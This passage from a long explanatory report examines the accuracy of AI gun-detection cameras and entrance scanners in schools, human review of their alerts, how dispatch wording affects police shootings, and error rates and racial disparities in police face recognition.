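| 1 in 100 | 320 | **244** | 405 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,118 | 604 | **450** |

The best setting, in bold, moves from low to high even though the cost of a miss stays the same. Omnilert's policy of forwarding anything that could be a firearm is best in the first row, where each false alarm takes only a glance to check. In the last row, that policy costs nearly five times as much as the high threshold because 2,000 false alarms a year bring the police.

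If a missed gun counts for a million points instead of 100,000, the low threshold becomes the best choice in the second row and the middle one in the third. The number of guns matters just as much. With one visible gun a year instead of ten, and a miss back at 100,000 points, the middle threshold is best in the first row and the high one in the other two. Vendors base their argument on how terrible a single miss can be, but the calculation multiplies the points for a miss by the number of guns that cameras actually see, which is very small in most schools.

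A district that cannot put a value on a child's safety can still use this by asking the vendor how many extra false alarms each setting produces per extra gun found, and then deciding whether that tradeoff is acceptable. In the invented figures, going from the middle threshold to the low one finds one more gun and produces 16,000 more false alarms. The district can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. At Kenwood, a cancelled alert still reached the police, and a district that prevents this can accept a lower threshold than one that does not.

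### What outsiders know about accuracy

These calculations require recall and false alarm rates from working cameras, and hardly any are public. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. Citing a 2024 *Security Journal* paper that Dong co-wrote, Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence of such systems preventing a shooting in a place like a school.

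Customers have not supplied the missing figures. Jacobs reports that Seminole County, where the clarinet set off a lockdown, would not disclose whether ZeroEyes had ever foiled a threat, and called the system an effective deterrent without giving figures. According to WYPR, Baltimore County's superintendent told the board in 2024 that her district's system mainly served as a deterrent, and that she knew of no way to count the people who might have acted differently without the cameras.

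Deterrence is hard to measure, but a district that installs the software school by school could compare how many weapons are found by other means in schools with and without it. This would take many schools and several years. However, if the benefit comes from students believing that the cameras can spot guns, it does not depend on whether the cameras can, and a sign at the door might deter as many people for much less than $2.6 million.

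Buyers of face recognition and fingerprint matching systems can consult tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has also run a challenge for tattoo recognition. ROC, whose face recognition software does well in NIST's rankings, says gun detection has no equivalent. Academic test sets such as CCTV-Gun exist, but vendors don't have to run their products on them. ROC advises buyers to question vendors' accuracy claims and ask to see detection on footage like their own, including footage with poor light, long distances and partly hidden guns. The advice is sound, but ROC stands to gain from seeming candid, and its guide gives no recall or false alarm rate for the company's own detector.

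A common benchmark would let a district drop the weakest products before it pays for a trial. The district would still need local tests, since detectors lose so much accuracy on unfamiliar cameras. For the benchmark to work, the organisers would have to keep the test footage secret so that vendors could not train on it. They would also have to include many hours of ordinary school life without any gun, because a test set full of guns cannot measure false alarms.

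### What a SAFETY Act designation means

Vendors often cite a federal designation instead of test results. Omnilert (2025) announced in March 2025, two months after the Antioch shooting, that its gun detector had received full SAFETY Act designation. It described the Act as one of the highest levels of accreditation from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and said that only effective products receive it. ZeroEyes has the same designation. Dave McWhorter, a consultant who worked on its application and had earlier helped run the DHS program, called the designation a testament to the platform's reliability (Security Systems News, *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*).

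Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 so that companies could sell anti-terrorism products without fear of ruinous lawsuits after an attack. On its website, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explains that designation under the act caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires the seller to carry. Designation also rules out punitive damages and sends any case to a federal court. A further step, certification, lets the seller use a defence otherwise meant for government contractors. DHS usually grants designations for five years, and sellers can renew them.

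These protections cover only claims that arise from an act of terrorism. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* that the designation limits the liability of clients such as schools if there is an act related to terrorism. It should therefore not affect a lawsuit about an ordinary false alarm, such as one that leads police to search a student at gunpoint over a bag of chips.

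Designation involves some scrutiny of whether a product works. Products that still lack enough evidence can receive a temporary designation, normally limited to 36 months. It covers trial use while the seller collects the efficacy data needed for the full one, according to DHS's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. Security Systems News reports that ZeroEyes had to show a history of successful deployment and thorough testing. But sellers explain in their own applications how their technology qualifies, according to DHS guidance, and the application process does not put competing products through the same test. A school therefore learns from the designation that DHS found the seller's evidence good enough for this purpose, but not how many guns the product misses or how often it mistakes a phone for one.

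### Tests of Evolv's scanners

Outsiders know more about Evolv's entrance scanners than about any camera-based gun detector. The scanners sense metal instead of using cameras, so their error rates don't apply to camera systems, but anyone planning a test can learn from how the scanners' tests went.

IPVM, a trade publication that investigates security products, obtained the unpublished version of a test of Evolv's scanner by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. The public version gave an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. The private version showed that the scanner found very small pistols 92 per cent of the time and knives 53 per cent of the time, and missed some kinds of knife on every attempt. Evaluators had recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

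The average score hid these failures because, by IPVM's account, it gave equal weight to finding knives and to showing a red icon when a tablet lost its connection. The test also left out laptops and umbrellas, which are well known for causing false alarms with these scanners. The draft report included a warning that such objects "will" produce false alerts, but this was changed to "may" in the published version after a comment from an Evolv executive.

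Evolv replied that it had only commented on drafts, that no scores had changed, and that customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. It argued that publishing the details would show attackers how to get past the scanners. NCS4 also denied that Evolv had edited the report, but said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and "are not research output". That weakens Evolv's earlier claim that the report was validation by an independent third party. NCS4 added that the company being tested approves the criteria, which is reason enough for buyers not to rely on the result.

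In the summer of 2024, New York City tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. City & State (2024) reports that the police released the results only after repeated requests from the press. The scanners gave 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, and the police recovered 12 knives and no guns. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, said the pilot was objectively a failure.

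The most useful result is the false positive rate, which was 4.3 per cent of scans. About 9 per cent of alerts were for weapons, if the knives are counted as correct alerts. If one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun and the scanners had found every gun, there would still have been more than 40 false positives for each one. The absence of guns proves less than the Legal Aid Society implied. Even with a scanner that never missed, finding no guns in 2,749 scans would not be surprising if the rate of gun carrying among riders were as high as about one in 900. The pilot also does not show whether any guns went undetected, because the published results include no trials with known weapons.

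ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the four-sentence police statement omitted how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused. Refusals matter because a rider with a gun has a strong reason to leave rather than be screened.

An entrance scanner can work with an error rate that would make a camera-based gun detector useless, because each person passes the scanner only once and an officer standing next to it can look in the bag immediately. If Baltimore County's cameras raised false alarms on 4.3 per cent of 1.2 million sightings a day, the district would get about 50,000 false alarms daily. Critics of both products complain of "too many false positives", but the numbers behind the complaints differ by a factor of thousands.

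### What a sound field test would record

A district could measure what it needs with two kinds of data, since ordinary operation reveals false alarms and staged trials reveal misses.

To measure false alarms, the district should log every alert for several months, with the camera, time, score, threshold and software version. Someone with no stake in the result should then record what each object was. The log should also show what each reviewer decided, how long the review took, and whether police came. To compare thresholds, the district can have the software store suspected guns that score too low for an alert, without sending them to anyone, and have those objects identified in the same way.

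A test of the false-alarm rate has to be large. At Baltimore County's rate, a school with 50 cameras would average about two false alarms a month and would have none in about one month in seven. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a month without a false alarm at one school, even if the product produces thousands a year across the district. A month-long test in the whole district would produce about 360 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent.

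To measure misses, testers should run the staged passes with replica guns at cameras they pick at random. They should record the type of gun, the distance, the light, how long the gun was in view and how many seconds passed before the alert. If the system reports 90 of 100 passes, its recall under those conditions is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. A hundred passes in front of one camera would be much less informative, because they would all share the same angle and light. The district should also check whether a camera could have seen each real gun that staff find in some other way.

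The people who run the test should set the criteria before it starts, without the vendor's approval, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. Evolv's objection about helping attackers is partly valid here, since attackers could use a list of the cameras that miss guns. The district can keep that list private and still publish the overall recall, the number of false alarms per camera and the threshold at which it measured them.

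## What human review adds, and where it fails

A quick human check can remove enough false alerts that most of the remaining ones are real. The detector in the earlier example raised 95 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 9 per cent were real. If reviewers pass on 95 per cent of the real alerts and dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones, the police receive about 90 real alerts and 50 false ones, so 64 per cent are real. At those rates, review multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

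This lowers recall, because the reviewers reject about 5 of the 95 guns that the software found. They also cannot catch a gun that the software missed, as it did at Antioch High School. An Omnilert executive told Undark that the shooter did not brandish his gun in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". A camera without the software may have recorded it, but reviewers had no reason to look without an alert.

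According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Baltimore County's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. So for every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district, and fewer than 4 of those (under 1 per cent) needed the police.

Omnilert's filter was about as strict as the reviewers in the example, but the district received almost no alerts that needed the police, probably because real guns were so rare among the flagged objects. A filter that rejects 96 per cent of objects passes one in 25, so it can raise the share of real guns at most 25-fold. The 96 per cent figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer who rejected pictures at random at that rate would produce the same figure. To judge the filter, the district would need to know how many real guns it rejected.

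If the 12 false positives a day that the students' lawyer cites are alerts that reached the district, reviewers must check about 300 flagged objects a day there. The district allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring, or about $5 per flagged object at that rate.

### When the reviewer and the network make the same mistake

The 64 per cent figure assumes that reviewers are equally likely to clear any false alarm. But the network filters out nearly all harmless sightings, and reviewers see only the one in 100,000 that looks most like a gun. A reviewer who is almost never wrong about ordinary pictures of students could do much worse on these images.

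Suppose 900 of the 1,000 false alarms are easy and 100 are hard, because the few pixels in the picture fit a gun about as well as a phone. A reviewer who passes 1 per cent of the easy ones and 41 per cent of the hard ones passes 9 + 41 = 50, the same total as before. If a second reviewer checked those 50 and the two reviewers' errors were independent, only two or three false alarms would get past both. Here about 17 do, nearly all of them hard, because the second reviewer also passes 41 per cent of the 41 hard ones.

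An Omnilert spokesperson said that the Kenwood image still looks like a gun to most people, even those who know that it isn't one, according to a Baltimore Banner story reposted by the police union FOP Lodge 4. Taki Allen disagreed. Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy.

The district's reviewers recognised the bag, so the evidence they had, which may have included video, was clear enough for a person to identify it. Omnilert could test its claim about "most people" by showing strangers the image with Allen's face blurred and asking what he is holding, without mentioning a gun. If most of them say "a gun", better analysts would not have helped much, and the company should give its analysts more to look at. At Lawton Chiles Middle School, where analysts confirmed a clarinet as a rifle, the same test would show how much the software's label had influenced them.

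### Reviewers who rarely see a real gun

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and US airport security officers.

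Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible reasons why people miss rare targets. People may become less able to tell targets from other things (lower sensitivity), or they may require more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion). Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards "no target", a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

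This shift can make a gun reviewer's statistics look better. Suppose a reviewer starts out missing 7 per cent of guns and passing 7 per cent of false alarms. If they become more reluctant to call an object a gun, and so miss 30 per cent of guns, but are no worse at telling guns from harmless objects, standard signal detection theory predicts that they will pass only 0.8 per cent of false alarms.

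| Reviewer | Real guns passed (of 95) | False alarms passed (of 1,000) | Share of passed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88 | 70 | 56% |
| Cautious | 67 | 8 | 90% |

A district that tracked only false alarms would congratulate the cautious reviewer, who rejects 21 more real guns.

It is less certain that gun reviewers shift in this direction, because the software has already done the searching and the reviewer mainly has to decide what one marked object is. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari, Lyu and others in which people classified items one at a time. As examples of a category became rarer, people without feedback widened the category to include doubtful items they would previously have left out, while people given feedback on each answer narrowed it. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a gun and never learns the outcome could therefore begin to accept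 phones as guns.

Most reviewers probably get lopsided feedback. They will hear about it if they pass a false alarm and police search a student, but they may never find out that an alert they cancelled was about a real gun. This should make them more likely to cancel alerts, though the experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2 to 5 per cent of images contained targets, whereas less than 1 per cent of Baltimore County alerts needed the police. But larger drops in prevalence went with larger shifts, so people reviewing gun alerts are not obviously less prone to the effect.

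The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only a burst of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. A monitoring centre could try this by showing reviewers a short series of staged gun pictures at the start of each shift. The session should run on a separate system so that a practice picture cannot trigger a police response at a school.

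### Trusting the machine's answer

A reviewer sees a picture only because software has labelled something in it a gun. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. On its page *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the Kenwood students, recommends training school staff to recognise this bias.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions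 because they also include the help from correct ones.

People who review gun alerts don't accept every label. Omnilert's reviewers reject 96 per cent of flagged objects, and the district's staff decline to call the police about nearly all the rest. Reviewers who are used to false alarms may even distrust the software too much. The label probably influences reviewers most when they cannot tell from the image alone whether the object is a gun.

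In a press release, Omnilert claims that its monitoring staff can verify a detection in as little as three seconds, which leaves hardly any time to look for signs that the label is wrong. A simple precaution would be to show reviewers the picture without the red box or the word "gun", ask what the person is holding, and only then reveal the software's answer. Reviewers who had already typed "clarinet" would have a reason to doubt the software's label before confirming it.

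### Race and the identification of weapons

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed people a Black or a white face, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked them to identify the object. When they had to answer very quickly, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) used a video game in which Black and white men appeared holding guns or harmless objects, such as phones, and players had to decide whether to shoot. Players shot armed Black men faster than armed white men, and under time pressure they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

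Researchers dispute how far these results apply to trained officers. In later work by Correll's group, police officers also reacted faster to armed Black men, but their decisions to shoot showed much less racial bias than those of civilians. James, James and Vila (2016) used lifelike simulators instead of buttons and found the opposite pattern, with officers slower to shoot armed Black suspects and less likely to shoot unarmed ones. Critics of the simulator study can reply that officers may take particular care when they know researchers are watching, while its defenders can point out that pressing a button in under a second has little in common with confronting someone.

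Much of this dispute doesn't apply to gun alerts, because an analyst at a screen judges the picture first. The analyst's job is to identify a small object quickly, so it resembles Payne's experiment more closely than police work does. This makes bias plausible, but it isn't evidence that analysts are biased. A vendor could test for bias by showing its analysts the same objects held by people with darker and lighter skin. It could also hide faces during the initial check, which would remove one cue with little downside.

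In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, a thesis based on police simulations, Forepaugh (2020) found that the threat described in the dispatch message affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did. Forepaugh calls the analysis preliminary. Even if the finding is right, race could still affect which messages officers receive, because reviewers or principals may be quicker to report students of some races than others.

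### From the dispatch message to the trigger

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, ran the experiment most relevant to what happens after a false alert. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, describes how more than 300 serving officers, armed with laser guns, listened to a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespasser and then faced a video on a large screen. Only some officers also heard an update about what the man was holding.

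Taylor told WRTV that the man on the screen matched the description and had his hands in his pockets, then quickly pulled something out. According to Inlander's *Study*, Taylor randomly assigned the officers to a version with a phone or one with a gun. These are the results for the phone version.

| What the dispatch update said | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
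| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

The man did the same thing each time, so the difference came from the message. A wrong report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot, and a correct report of a phone cut it by almost four-fifths. If the officers were split evenly among the three messages and two objects, each percentage comes from about 50 officers and could be off by about 13 points. An error of that size is too small to explain the 34-point gap between officers told about a gun and officers told nothing.

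Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, in which people hold on to their initial understanding of an event and overlook evidence against it. A simpler possibility is that, if reports of a gun are usually right, an officer who has heard one should expect a gun, and will shoot by mistake more often in the few cases where the report is wrong. The shooting rates don't show which explanation is right. In both, a careful officer can make a fatal mistake because someone else got the information wrong. Taylor also rejects the view that officers always put their own safety first, and says they tried to avoid both kinds of error.

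Every officer in the phone group met a man who suddenly drew a dark object, so the 62 per cent is not the chance that a false gun alert ends in a shooting. Most people whom police stop don't make such a movement, though a startled teenager with a phone in his pocket easily could. If one person in 100 did, and officers behaved as they did in the simulator, a report of a gun would lead to about six shootings per 1,000 stops, compared with about three if the dispatcher had not mentioned an object. These encounters are invented, and real officers may have cover, distance or a partner.

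The dispatch messages in Taylor's experiment did not mention software. In Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, he says that word of a weapon affects how officers interpret later behaviour "regardless of the source". This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the source. Officers might trust an AI alert more than a nervous caller because the alert comes with a picture, or less because they have seen several false alerts.

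Police can limit the harm even when the message is wrong. In a later simulation reported by KUNM, Taylor tested 313 officers in Colorado, New York and Connecticut. The dispatcher again said that the person appeared to be holding a gun. Among officers who pointed their guns at the person, 64 per cent fired when the person drew a phone, close to the 62 per cent in the earlier study. Among those who held the muzzle lower, at navel level, 30 per cent fired. A lower muzzle gives the officer slightly more time to see the object, so it could help in any false alarm where officers have already drawn their guns.

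### Who should review an alert

According to ZeroEyes, its analysts are US military and law enforcement veterans who work around the clock. A central team sees images from many customers and is on duty when a school's safety office may be closed. The Kenwood alert, for example, came after seven in the evening. But although the analysts know what guns look like, they are less likely than a school employee to know that the band rehearses near the camera.

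Local staff also have different incentives from the vendor. A vendor whose analysts dismiss an alert about a real gun may face a lawsuit and lose customers, while the students and the school bear most of the harm from a false alarm. An analyst in doubt therefore has good reason to pass the picture on. This does little damage under Baltimore County's procedure, where district staff decide next, but much more where the vendor's approval is enough to send police.

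Adding a second reviewer can reduce either false alarms or missed guns, depending on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the example with 100 hard false alarms and assumes that each reviewer independently passes 95 per cent of real guns.

| Rule | Real guns passed (of 95) | False alarms passed (of 1,000) | Share of passed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 50 | 64% |
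| Both must confirm | 86 | 17 | 84% |
| Either may confirm | 95 | 83 | 53% |

A sensible compromise is to send the alert if both reviewers say "gun", cancel it if neither does, and look at more video if they disagree. The reviewers should answer separately, because a second person who knows the first answer may repeat it. In Wolfe's experiments, two people searching together did no better at finding rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases to a single reader's work did not improve sensitivity over having two readers, so practice pictures may not fully replace a second reviewer.

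More video can help in a way that more reviewers cannot, because a frame taken a second later may show that the object is a bag being folded or a phone lighting up. Omnilert says its alerts include still images and a short clip. The clip is most useful if reviewers have time to play it, so a vendor could let them confirm an obvious rifle immediately and allow another 20 seconds for a doubtful object in a hand. Live video is better for seeing where the person has gone and whether they have put the object down.

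### Making a cancellation reach the officers

After the principal at Kenwood missed the cancellation of an alert, the district told administrators to contact its school safety director or the executive director of schools if they have concerns. The rule is reasonable, but it relies on a worried administrator remembering it. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, so police also need to be able to see the cancellation.

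The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before they send anyone. Designated reviewers would also have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation. The check could take seconds and might have stopped the response at Kenwood if the dispatcher had known the report came from Omnilert. The school resource officer phoned the precinct, so the dispatcher would first have had to ask where the report came from.

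The rule on overrides needs an exception for people who see a gun themselves. Reviewers sometimes cancel alerts about real guns, and a teacher who then sees a pistol should call the police without asking anyone's permission. Dispatchers could ask whether the caller has seen the weapon in person or only in the alert, because a new sighting is new evidence, while the reviewers have already judged the image in a cancelled alert.

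Officers should also hear how uncertain the report is. The Lawyers' Committee wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. The first officer at Kenwood was responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", which is a very different message from "camera software flagged a possible gun and nobody has confirmed it". The message should leave out the confidence score, because most people would take "90 per cent" to mean that nine in ten such alerts are real. ZeroEyes' alerts name the type of gun, which helps if the analysts are right but could make a mistaken report more convincing.

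Sending officers the picture is worthwhile, but the students' allegation that the Kenwood officers had it suggests that this isn't enough. An officer driving to a possible shooting cannot study a small image, so a dispatcher or supervisor should look at it and describe it over the radio, including any doubt about what it shows. Even a cautious message may fail, because officers might hear only the word "gun". A police department could test its own dispatch wording, including a late cancellation, by repeating Taylor's simulation and counting how many officers still shoot the man with the phone.

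## The same failures in face recognition and number-plate reading

Face recognition systems and number-plate readers also confuse look-alikes and make mistakes on pictures unlike their training data. A face search may return a different person who looks similar, while a plate reader may mistake a 2 for a 7 or match a plate with the same characters from another state. The main difference is that officers can catch plate errors more easily. Anyone can compare a plate with an alert in a few seconds, but most people are poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger.

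### Searching for somebody who may not be in the database

A face search starts with a probe, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. A neural network converts the probe into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The software compares this template with the templates of a gallery of stored photographs, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns the photographs with the highest scores.

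NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes two ways to set up such a search. The software can return only the faces that score above a threshold, as an airline would want at a boarding gate. Or it can return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low their scores, and leave the choice to a human reviewer. Police investigations have traditionally used the second. If the person in the probe is in the gallery and the picture is good, the right face will usually be among the eight. If the person is not in the gallery, the software still returns eight faces, all of them wrong.

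Researchers call a face search "open-set identification" when the person in the image may not be in the database. Without a minimum similarity threshold, the search always returns a candidate, whereas a gun detector can process an image of a clarinet and return nothing.

The reliability of the top candidate depends on who is in the gallery as well as on the algorithm. Suppose police search for 100 culprits, 60 of whom have photographs in the gallery. An algorithm that correctly identified all 60 would still put an innocent person at the top of each of the other 40 lists. A high score makes a match more likely, but NIST warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, so one product's scores may range from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000.

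An investigator would want to know whether the person in a probe photograph is in the gallery at all. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate this when the gallery holds several photographs of the top candidate. If the probe shows that person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. If those photographs rank 900th and 4,000th, the first one probably resembled the probe by chance. The paper reports that a classifier trained on these ranks worked with four face-matching programs, including on blurred and low-resolution probes, with similar accuracy across demographic groups. The method cannot be used for a candidate who has only one photograph on file.

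### How a large gallery multiplies false matches

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of 10 million faces produces about 10 false candidates.

The chance of at least one false candidate follows from the same figures. In NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a search for an absent person avoids a false positive only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold, so

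false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

| Faces in the gallery | Average false candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of a false candidate at 1 per cent when searching a gallery of 10 million faces, police would need a false match rate of one in a billion. Raising the match threshold brings the rate closer to that, but the search will also miss more people who are in the gallery.

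The formula assumes that the software compares the probe with each stored face separately and that the comparisons are independent. NIST notes that most search algorithms compare faces separately, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate about the same as the gallery grows. Buyers cannot tell from the false match rate alone which kind of algorithm they have, so they need a test with a gallery as large as their own.

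Searching a larger gallery also turns up closer look-alikes. The most similar stranger among 1,000 faces may be easy to rule out, but the most similar among 10 million may fool a careful examiner. Identical twins are the extreme case, like the phone and the pistol that look the same on camera.

The same calculation applies to cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. If 10,000 people enter a stadium and the list has 10,000 faces, a false match rate of one in a million produces about 100 false alerts, even if nobody on the list is there. NIST cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system generated thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

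### From good portraits to street footage

The best algorithms do extremely well on good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, reports that it came first in all the mugshot identification categories in NIST's latest results, including a search of 12 million identities. It also reports cutting its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry. The company selected these figures from NIST's results itself, and readers can't tell from a ranking or a percentage reduction how many errors remain.

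Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, sets out when a search should work. According to Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, it will succeed every time if five conditions hold:

- the algorithm is a recent, leading one
- the person is in the database
- the stored photograph is not too old
- nobody has manipulated the picture
- the picture has only limited quality problems.

He adds exceptions, including twins and partly covered faces. Police can buy a good algorithm, but they have little control over the other four conditions.

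Pictures used to test face recognition can differ greatly from security-camera images, as Britain's national test shows. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, including selfies and outdoor snapshots, and searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, mostly police custody images. With no minimum similarity score set, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

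The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in these pictures. In a picture from a full HD camera with a 90-degree lens, the eyes of a person 15 metres away would be about 4 pixels apart. The result of nearly 100 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy for faces on the far side of a shop.

A poor probe like that is an example of covariate shift, in which a familiar kind of object appears under unfamiliar conditions. It can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother gives an example in which a face of just 32 by 24 pixels scored highly against a picture of a different person. The image may have had too little detail for the network to tell the faces apart, so that it produced similar templates for different people. Grother also reports that both misses and false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera.

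Old photographs also cause errors. In a NIST test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, the software missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It did best with people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60.

Newer algorithms tolerate much worse pictures. In 2026, Grother used ten algorithms to search for a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people. They ranked it first even when the search photograph showed him in shadow or with his head turned 90 degrees. However, photographs of one man cannot provide an error rate for police work, and NIST acknowledges that its images do not cover every kind of defect.

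### Who gets falsely matched

The National Physical Laboratory also searched for the volunteers after removing their photographs from the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The table shows how often these searches returned a wrong candidate, and how often searches found the right person when their photograph was in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
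|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for an absent Black woman returned a false candidate about one time in ten, while searches for white men returned none. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 15 per cent, but chance cannot explain the gap. The rate for Asian volunteers was also high, at 4.0 per cent.

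Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false candidates, but the software then found people at unequal rates, identifying 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white ones and 87 per cent of Black ones. A miss usually benefits a guilty person in the probe image and harms the victim who wants the crime solved.

A false match harms the person whose stored photograph comes up, rather than the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the probes showed the same mix of people as police arrests. The next table compares the laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.70 with the arrest figures it cites.

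| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women make up about one in a hundred arrests but about one in eleven of these false candidates. The exact shares would change with another gallery, since this one held equal numbers from each group and the real database does not. The real database also holds about 19 million images, which gives the software roughly a hundred times as many chances to find a look-alike. False positive rates at any given threshold could therefore be much higher in practice, unless the algorithm adjusts for gallery size.

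Police do not use the strictest setting. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the algorithm at its operational setting returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Fewer suspects can be a good result, because a search for somebody who is not in the database should return nobody. But the police also had a genuine concern, because raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 made the software miss 7 more people in every 100 whose photographs were on file,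 and the increase would probably be greater with poor street footage. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, the forces would need to know how many of the lost suspects were the right people.

The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm for a planned national face-matching service, according to the Home Office's second *Summary* (2025).

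American tests found the same problem in algorithms other than Cognitec's. In one example from NIST's tests, an algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. The test gallery included more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to confuse them, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group had a rate more than three times that of East European women, so a buyer can avoid much of the inequality by choosing well.

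NIST found the large gaps in false positives even with good portraits. It attributes them to training data that lacked diversity and to developers who did not train their algorithms to equalise the error rates. Critics sometimes blame poor pictures of dark skin, and NIST agrees that underexposure can cause misses. For existing systems, NIST suggests setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, so that no group exceeds the limit. Every group then loses some correct matches.

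### People choosing from a list of candidates

Police forces rely on people to reject the wrong candidates. In Britain, a trained operator examines the results, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. The value of these checks depends on how well people can compare unfamiliar faces.

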